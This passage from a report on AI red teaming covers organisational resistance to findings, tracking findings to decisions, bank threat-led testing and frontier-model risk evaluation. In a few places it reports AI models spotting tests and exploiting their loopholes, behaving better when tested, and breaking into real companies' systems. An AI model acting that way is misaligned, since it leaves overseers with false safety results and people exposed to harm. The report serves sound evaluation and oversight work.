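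The last row matters because companies disagree about when they owe anyone an explanation. Anthropic published its findings, while Google decided telling the three companies was enough. In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asks for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose. The Defense Science Board lists leaks among the reasons red teams fail, because decision-makers stop trusting a team that talks to outsiders. The company can respect both concerns if the testers don't talk to outsiders and someone else has a clear duty to disclose the findings. It should name that person before the test, because afterwards everyone will have an incentive to think the harm was small.

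### When managers don't want the finding

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study from China, gives the best account of what happens to AI red teams inside organisations. It is based on interviews with 17 people who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. Some worked for technology companies or outside testing firms, and others were university researchers or had taken part in government projects.

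Eleven of them described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before its release. Acting on a finding about the basic design at that stage requires expensive changes and delays the launch. Ren and colleagues call the result *organisational resistance*.

One interviewee said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that his team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another interviewee's team got a weather-forecasting system to invent weather disasters, and managers at first thought the more entertaining ones might help promote the product. The team also found a way to pause the weather sensors connected to the system, and the blue team could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture. The managers, who he said "want the blue team to win", were now furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

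Managers who order a test to stop may be protecting people rather than hiding something. If people were relying on those sensors, the managers were right to halt the attack but wrong to leave the flaw unaddressed afterwards. Written test limits would have settled beforehand whether the team could test the sensors. The limits would also have made it harder for managers to use safety as an excuse and for testers to ignore it.

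The red teams were also in a weak position to argue. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. An intern who finds a flaw in a senior engineer's design needs the backing of someone powerful, which the Defense Science Board calls "top cover".

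Other teams met no resistance because their work was too narrow to cause any. One interviewee's team checked whether a social media company's bot would use banned words in its comments. Each of the four members had part of the keyword list, and they discussed only the list. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A bot could pass either test and still give dangerous medical advice in ordinary words.

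Ren and colleagues use the term *organisational mediocracy* for an organisation doing just enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at an online shopping company said her company didn't want to be the least compliant in the industry, so it aimed to be "the second least". This is a problem for using organisational risk to choose tests, because if an organisation's main concern is a fine, it will test for whatever leads to a fine.

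The study also complicates the advice to give testers inside knowledge. One interviewee said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults in that training, and so attack where the developers expect it. Another said that a manager had told his team not to bother with methods already described online because the engineers would have fixed those, though a test should check whether they had. Ren and colleagues call these habits *organisational inertia* and suggest bringing in outsiders.

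In a more encouraging account, the developers of a therapy chatbot contacted test users who showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor to help them, because the developers felt responsible for people helping with the test.

The sample was small and unusual. Ren and colleagues recruited interviewees through social networks, then asked them to recommend others. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, five were university researchers and only two were women. Ren and colleagues heard only the interviewees' side of these disputes, not the bosses' or clients'. Both accounts of pressure to let the blue team win came from employees of outside testing firms, which may depend on a client for their next contract. The keyword lists partly reflect Chinese rules on online content. The study is good evidence that these things happen, but it can't show how often, in China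 or elsewhere.

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, so that testers raise problems before the organisation has spent much on a design. The Defense Science Board gave similar advice in 2003. Military staff had told it that they needed red teams before money, and therefore careers, depended on a concept. The Board added that a heavy-handed red team can end work on a promising idea if it arrives too early. Neither group compared early testing with late testing. For the website agent, a sensible compromise would be to let the testers read the plan and spend a day or two with the first working version, well before anyone announces a launch date.

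### From a finding to a decision

Managers can ignore a finding most easily when nobody has to decide what to do about it. So every finding should have a written record that stays open until a named person closes it. Janssen's template for boards is a useful start, though a single finding needs a shorter record. The template records the unresolved risks, the managers' response, the decision (to approve, approve with conditions, defer, redesign or reject) and the events that would require another review.

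Suppose the testers sign in as one of the separated couple, ask about "my order" and receive the other person's new address. They rate the *severity* as critical, using the scale the company agreed before the test. The executive may think this too harsh, since few customers share an email address. The record should then keep both ratings and the reasons for each. The company can reasonably consider how rarely a problem occurs when deciding what to do first, but rarity doesn't reduce the harm to the person affected.

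The finding then needs two owners. An engineer owns the repair, and the executive, as risk owner, owns the decision. If the record lists only the engineer, a repair that turns out to need more money may stall, because the engineer can't approve the spending. If only the executive is listed, work on the repair might not start.

The *deadline* should come with a default outcome that applies if the date passes and nobody has acted. Without one, the launch usually goes ahead even if the deadline is missed. Under the company's specification, a critical leak means the agent launches with access only to the help pages, which gives the people who want the full version a reason to get the leak repaired.

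Someone other than the engineer should run the retest, using the original attack and variations on it, and check that customers can still find their own orders.

Anthropic's experience with its training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, supports separating repairs from retests. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and let none of those back into training until someone had fixed and re-certified it. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use too long. The website company could require a second person to agree before anyone closes a finding as a false alarm.

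The retest should also cover other places where the same fault might exist. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of test records, and one of those contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious. The website company needs to check only whether the order-history page and the delivery emails also identify customers by email address alone.

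Some risk will remain after the repair, and the risk owner has to accept it in writing or refuse to launch. The *written acceptance* should state what could still happen, who could be harmed, why the company is going ahead, and when the acceptance expires. The Defense Science Board wants organisations to consider a red team's findings seriously but doesn't expect them to agree with every one. An executive may therefore overrule the testers for good reasons, and recording those reasons lets somebody evaluate them later.

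The executive is accepting a risk that customers will bear without having agreed to it. This hardly matters if the risk is minor, but if it is critical, someone more senior who has no stake in the launch should also have to sign off on it.

Here is how the records for two findings might look, with invented details. The company repairs one fault and accepts the other:

| | Couple with a shared email address | Agent confirms that somebody is a customer |
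|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Critical | Minor |
| **Owner of the repair** | The engineer in charge of customer accounts | None needed |
| **Owner of the decision** | The executive in charge of customer service | The same |
| **Deadline and default** | 30 November; otherwise launch with the help pages alone | Decide before launch; otherwise the agent stops answering such questions |
| **Retest** | Another tester repeats the attack with 20 pairs of customers and checks the delivery emails | None until the agent changes |
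| **Accepted in writing** | People who share a password can still see each other's orders. The executive and the managing director sign | A visitor who already knows an email address can learn that its owner shops here. The executive signs |
| **Acceptance expires** | After six months, or after any change to how customers sign in | After a year, or if the company starts selling anything sensitive |
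| **Change to the list of concerns** | Add "people who share an account can find each other" | None |

In the last row, the result goes back to the people who held the premortem. They were originally concerned that the agent would reveal private information to a visitor. They now know that part of the danger comes from how the company identifies its customers, and that it existed before anyone proposed an agent. If a team repaired only the agent and closed the record, the same address would still be exposed on another page.

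Majumdar and colleagues left open when such a finding should restart the strategic discussion. The company could reconvene the group if a finding is critical, involves a harm nobody had listed, or needs a repair that would change what the product does or whether it is worth the money. The couple's case qualifies because it is critical. The agent's tendency to confirm who is a customer meets none of these conditions, so recording it is enough.

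When the group does meet, it should be free to change its earlier decision. It might postpone the agent and spend the money on customer accounts, or keep the agent away from orders for good. The Defense Science Board described an Air Force red team that judged itself by whether its data had changed a development plan or a purchase. The company could similarly count the findings that changed the agent, the launch or the list of concerns. If several rounds of serious findings change none of these, the finance director should ask why the company is still paying for the tests.

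## How finance and frontier AI tie tests to risk analysis

Financial regulators already require something close to what Pendleton and colleagues propose. In *threat-led penetration testing*, a bank decides which of its services matter most, specialists study who might attack them, and testers imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems. The test covers the whole organisation, including help-desk staff who might reset a password for a stranger, whereas an ordinary penetration test looks for technical faults, often in a single system.

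Britain's programme, CBEST, had been running for ten years by 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024). The European Central Bank (ECB) published a common European method, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for the EU's most important financial firms.

The Act requires testing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out who does what and by when, and TIBER-EU explains how to carry out the tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) points out that only the Act and the regulation are legally binding.

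### From critical functions to a repair plan

*Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires a threat-led penetration test (TLPT) at least every three years, though the authority in charge can ask a firm to test more or less often. The requirement applies to banks whose failure would threaten the financial system, the largest exchanges and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can excuse a firm if its importance or its risks don't justify a test, and can require other firms to test.

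*Critical functions.* The process starts when the authority notifies the firm. The firm appoints a *control team*, the few employees who will know about the test, and has six months to submit a document stating which functions the test will cover. For each function, the firm must consider how much a failure would damage the rest of the financial sector, how much its own daily business depends on the function, and whether another firm could take it over. The firm's board approves the document, and then the authority does. The testers' targets, called *flags*, are in the computer systems behind these functions. If a bank chooses its payments service, for example, a flag might be the ability to approve a payment to an outside account, without sending it.

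*Threat intelligence.* An outside company then spends about four weeks investigating what an attacker could find out about this bank and its weak points, and who would attack it and how. For the imaginary bank, it might discover that employees list their job titles online, and that a criminal group has been phoning help desks and posing as staff.

*Scenarios.* The intelligence company proposes attacks that differ in who carries them out and how, and the leader of the control team chooses at least three. One may describe a threat that nobody has seen yet, but the others must be based on the intelligence. Unfamiliar threats therefore make up at most a third of the scenarios, whereas AI researchers have left open how much testing should go to them. The regulation gives no reason for this limit. Even the scenario for an unfamiliar threat follows a plan, so it doesn't provide the free exploration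 that found many failures in language models.

*Covert live test.* The testers write a plan and, once the control team and the authority have approved it, attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The blue team isn't told, because staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual and the bank would learn little about how they normally respond. Everyone who does know refers to the test by a code name.

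Testers who get stuck can receive a *leg-up*, which is information or access from the control team. If the imaginary bank's help desk refuses all the testers' requests for a new password, the control team might give them an ordinary employee's account. The bank then learns that its help desk resisted the attack and what an intruder could have done if it hadn't.

A test on live systems could crash them or damage data, so the control team assesses these risks beforehand and can suspend the test. The ECB tells banks to use their contracts with testers to forbid certain methods, such as bribing or threatening employees. If the blue team notices the attack, the control team tries to continue the test in secret and keep a false alarm from spreading.

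*Joint replay.* When the test ends, the bank tells the blue team about it. The testers have four weeks to report what they did, and the blue team then writes its own account. Within ten weeks of the end of the test, the two sides go through the attack and the defence together. Both are needed because only the testers know when they copied a file, for instance, and only the defenders can check whether an alarm went off and who dismissed it. They also do a *purple teaming* exercise, in which they work together on weaknesses from the test or on attacks that the testers had no chance to try. The ECB made this exercise mandatory when it updated TIBER-EU in 2025.

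Once the authority has accepted both reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For every finding, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed repair and its priority, the expected completion date, the staff responsible, and the risk of not carrying out the repair.

| Step | Who does the work | Who checks it | Time or number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical functions | The control team | The firm's board and the authority | Within 6 months of the notification |
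| Threat intelligence | An outside intelligence company | The control team and the authority | Usually about 4 weeks |
| Scenarios | The leader of the control team, from the intelligence company's proposals | The authority | At least 3 |
| Covert live test | The testers | The control team and the authority | At least 12 weeks |
| Joint replay | The testers and the blue team | The authority checks both sides' reports | Within 10 weeks of the end of the test |
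| Remediation plan | The firm | The firm's supervisors | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting the reports |

A firm that used all the time allowed would need about 60 weeks (26 + 4 + 12 + 10 + 8), not counting the time the authority takes to approve each document. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives cost and staff time as reasons not to test more often than about every three years.

The authority issues a certificate confirming that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure. The test has no pass or fail result, so a bank could receive the certificate even if the testers reached every flag.

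The firm pays for its own test and chooses what to include, but two rules make the result easier to trust. The authority can reject the scope, the testers or the plan, and the most important banks must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff for two of every three tests.

### What the British tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The intelligence companies most often warned of skilled state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The most common scenarios began with a compromised supplier, a deceived employee or an insider.

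Many of the weaknesses that let the testers in were basic, even though the testers were imitating sophisticated attackers. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Firms hadn't installed security updates, gave accounts more access than they needed, or didn't separate critical systems from the rest of the network. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which contributed to the review, describes a real criminal group, Scattered Spider, that persuades help-desk staff to reset passwords.

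The review counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. It doesn't give the number that failed, so readers can't use it to calculate a success rate or tell whether firms are getting harder to attack.

A firm could find passwords in a spreadsheet without hiring people to imitate a foreign intelligence service. A threat-led test also shows that an attacker could use those particular passwords to reach the payments system, which helps a large bank decide which of its thousands of small faults to repair first. But a firm that already knows its basic security is poor should probably fix that before paying for such a test. The ECB likewise designed TIBER-EU for firms whose technology is already fairly well managed.

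Firms also rated their own use of threat intelligence, giving themselves the highest marks for collecting and analysing it and the lowest for planning what they needed it for. The Bank of England warns that a firm may therefore produce intelligence that doesn't match its business needs. So connecting risks to tests seems to be the weak part even in the industry with the most practice at it. These were self-assessments, however, and the firms said they had exceeded their targets in every area.

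### Whether the tests reduce harm

The Bank, which helps to run CBEST, calls it a "highly effective regulatory assessment tool", but its review gives no figures on later break-ins, losses or disruption to support this. The EU's regulation also relies on practical experience. For example, its 12-week minimum comes from earlier TIBER-EU tests, not from a comparison of shorter and longer tests.

The lessons seem to spread slowly. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) said that its findings "again" showed the importance of basic security, and two years later the findings were much the same. The tests may still be working, because the Bank may have tested different firms each time and each firm may have repaired its own faults. Attackers also tend to use the easiest way in, so basic weaknesses would appear in the results even if they were becoming rarer.

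It would be difficult to measure how the tests affect harm. Regulators choose the largest firms for testing, so tested firms differ from untested ones in other ways. Targeted tests of AI agents have the same problem. Serious break-ins are also rare, so with 13 tests a year, it might take a long time to get a clear result.

A more modest study would be feasible, in which testers repeat the attacks that succeeded in a firm's previous test and the regulator publishes the share that still work. That would at least show whether firms repair what the tests find. The Bank already advises firms to check that repairs work and to measure how much they reduce the risk, instead of counting completed tasks. For example, a firm can close a finding about a spreadsheet of passwords by deleting the spreadsheet, but employees with nowhere better to keep their passwords will soon make another.

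CBEST provides good evidence that threat-led tests find usable routes into important systems. It is not yet known whether fewer customers suffer harm as a result.

### Risk scenarios for general-purpose models

The EU asks developers of the most capable AI models to follow a similar sequence. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for models that pose *systemic risk*, meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

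A developer that signs starts by identifying the risks its model might pose. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer then writes scenarios for each risk. For cyberattacks, a scenario might involve a gang with modest skills that uses the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. Next, the developer runs *model evaluations*, which test whether the model can do what the scenario requires, such as finding a way into a simulated network. It combines the results with other evidence, estimates the risk, and decides whether the risk is acceptable under criteria set in advance.

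The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected abilities and behaviour. In this respect, it suits AI better than the financial rules do.

The US standards agency NIST offers a looser version in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI. In *Map*, one of the framework's four functions, the organisation describes what the system is for, who will use it, which parts come from suppliers, and whom it could harm. This should give the organisation enough information to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead, so Map is similar to strategic red teaming. In *Measure*, another of the functions, the organisation chooses ways to measure the risks identified in Map, starting with the most significant, and records which risks it won't or can't measure.

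However, the framework doesn't require anyone to turn a risk into a scenario with an attacker and an attack path. The company with the website agent could list "privacy" under Map, run a standard privacy benchmark under Measure, and miss the case of the couple who share an email address.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of advanced models. The report notes that most such efforts are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

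### A worked case from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) shows how a developer can derive specific tests from the behaviour of real attackers. The researchers began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence group. They used these to identify seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware, and divided each into stages.

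They then looked for the stages that required the most time, effort or skill from attackers. Suppose an attack has four stages that take a criminal 1, 2, 40 and 2 days, or 45 days in total. An AI model that instantly completes one of the two-day stages saves the criminal about 4% of that time. A model that only halves the 40-day stage saves about 44%. An impressive score on a test of the first ability might be a poor indicator of danger, so a developer with limited time should test the second.

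The researchers built 50 challenges covering different stages of an attack, from gathering information to exploiting a weakness and writing malware. They also looked at stages that earlier tests had often neglected, such as hiding from defenders and keeping access to a system after breaking in. They concluded that the models of early 2025 were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough abilities. Models broke into real companies in 2026, so that conclusion is well out of date, but the method doesn't depend on it.

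The method depends on records that cover only the attempts Google noticed, by people using the AI available at the time. If a stage was too hard for those models, few attackers would have tried to use AI for it, and the records wouldn't show how much a better model could help. Studying the resources each stage requires partly solves this problem, because a stage that requires a lot stands out whether or not anyone has tried to automate it. The seven types would still leave out any new kind of attack that only a capable model could carry out.

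### The most capable attackers

AI developers also have to protect their models from theft. Anyone who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, has the model. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider how to test a developer's defences against foreign governments that might want to steal the weights.

Their agenda, published in July 2026, grades attackers by ability. Companies can generally hire a red team to imitate persistent criminals or hackers, and sometimes a leading hacking organisation. No commercial service can fully imitate a well-resourced government, and there is no standard specification for a test that tries to. A developer could pass an expensive test and wrongly believe that its weights are safe from such a government.

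Banks probably have the same problem. British testers often imitate state hackers, but the minimum team under EU rules is a manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each. Such a team can copy a government's known methods for 12 weeks, but not its budget, spies or patience.

Gekker and colleagues would compensate by giving testers a head start, which might be an employee's login, access to a building, detailed knowledge of the systems, or the network access that a secret software flaw would provide. These resemble the leg-ups in financial tests, except that testers would have them from the beginning. The specification would also state how many years of expert work the test requires, because companies often give red teams too little time or forbid the methods that would work. It would set deadlines for repairs, perhaps two weeks for an urgent fault and four for a serious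 one, followed by a retest.

More than 20 experts helped choose the agenda's priorities, and the specification ranked second for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Three of the agenda's twelve authors work for Irregular, the company that set up the tests from which several models reached real companies' systems. Irregular sells red teaming, so it could profit from the recommendation, and it helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. The agenda discloses all of this except the incidents, and RAND, a research organisation, had independent reviewers look for bias. The gap the agenda describes is still plausible, because a company that sells these tests has little to gain from admitting their limits.

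The agenda also calls for research into whether security assessments work, including whether companies that do well in them have fewer incidents afterwards. The financial sector hasn't published an answer to that after a decade of testing, so AI developers would do well to start collecting the data now.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The finance and frontier AI industries both identify what would do serious harm, work out who could cause it, and then choose the tests. This is easier for a bank for three reasons.

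Banks have long records of real attackers. AI developers have something similar for cyberattacks, as Google DeepMind's work shows, but hardly any cases of someone building a biological weapon with a model's help. The incidents of 2026 provide a few real examples of models exceeding their limits. For most of the gravest risks, developers have to rely on imagined scenarios. The financial rules allow only one such scenario in a test.

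A bank's critical functions also change slowly. It will still be sending payments in three years, so it can compare one test with the next. A general-purpose model has no fixed function, and its developer may replace it within months, so it might be out of use before a 60-week process finished.

In finance, the supervising authority approves the scope, the intelligence report and the test plan, receives weekly updates, and sees the results. Developers that sign the EU's code send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, which gives it some oversight, but it doesn't oversee every evaluation from start to finish. NIST's framework involves no supervisor. A developer that chose convenient scenarios would therefore be less likely to be caught than a bank that did the same.

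Secrecy also works differently in the two fields. A bank can keep a test secret from its staff so that they behave as they normally would. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Keeping the test secret from the developer's staff wouldn't prevent this, because the model itself can detect the test.

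The website agent is closer to a bank's payments service than to a general-purpose model. It has one job, the company can list what it must protect, and real customers' chats will soon show what people try. The company has no supervisor to approve its plans and can't spend 60 weeks on a test, but it could use the covert test and the replay on a small scale.

The earlier tests can show whether the agent leaks customer data, but not whether anyone would notice. A few weeks after the launch, the finance director could have a tester add two invented customers to the live database and try to get the agent to reveal one's address while signed in as the other. The support staff who read samples of the chats wouldn't know about the test. If the agent refuses every time, the finance director could allow a leg-up, in which the tester plants a chat that already contains the leaked address. Afterwards,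 the tester and the support staff would review the chats together to work out when somebody should have raised the alarm. The company's existing test limits exclude the live website, so this test would need separate written permission. The tester would also have to leave real customers' records alone.
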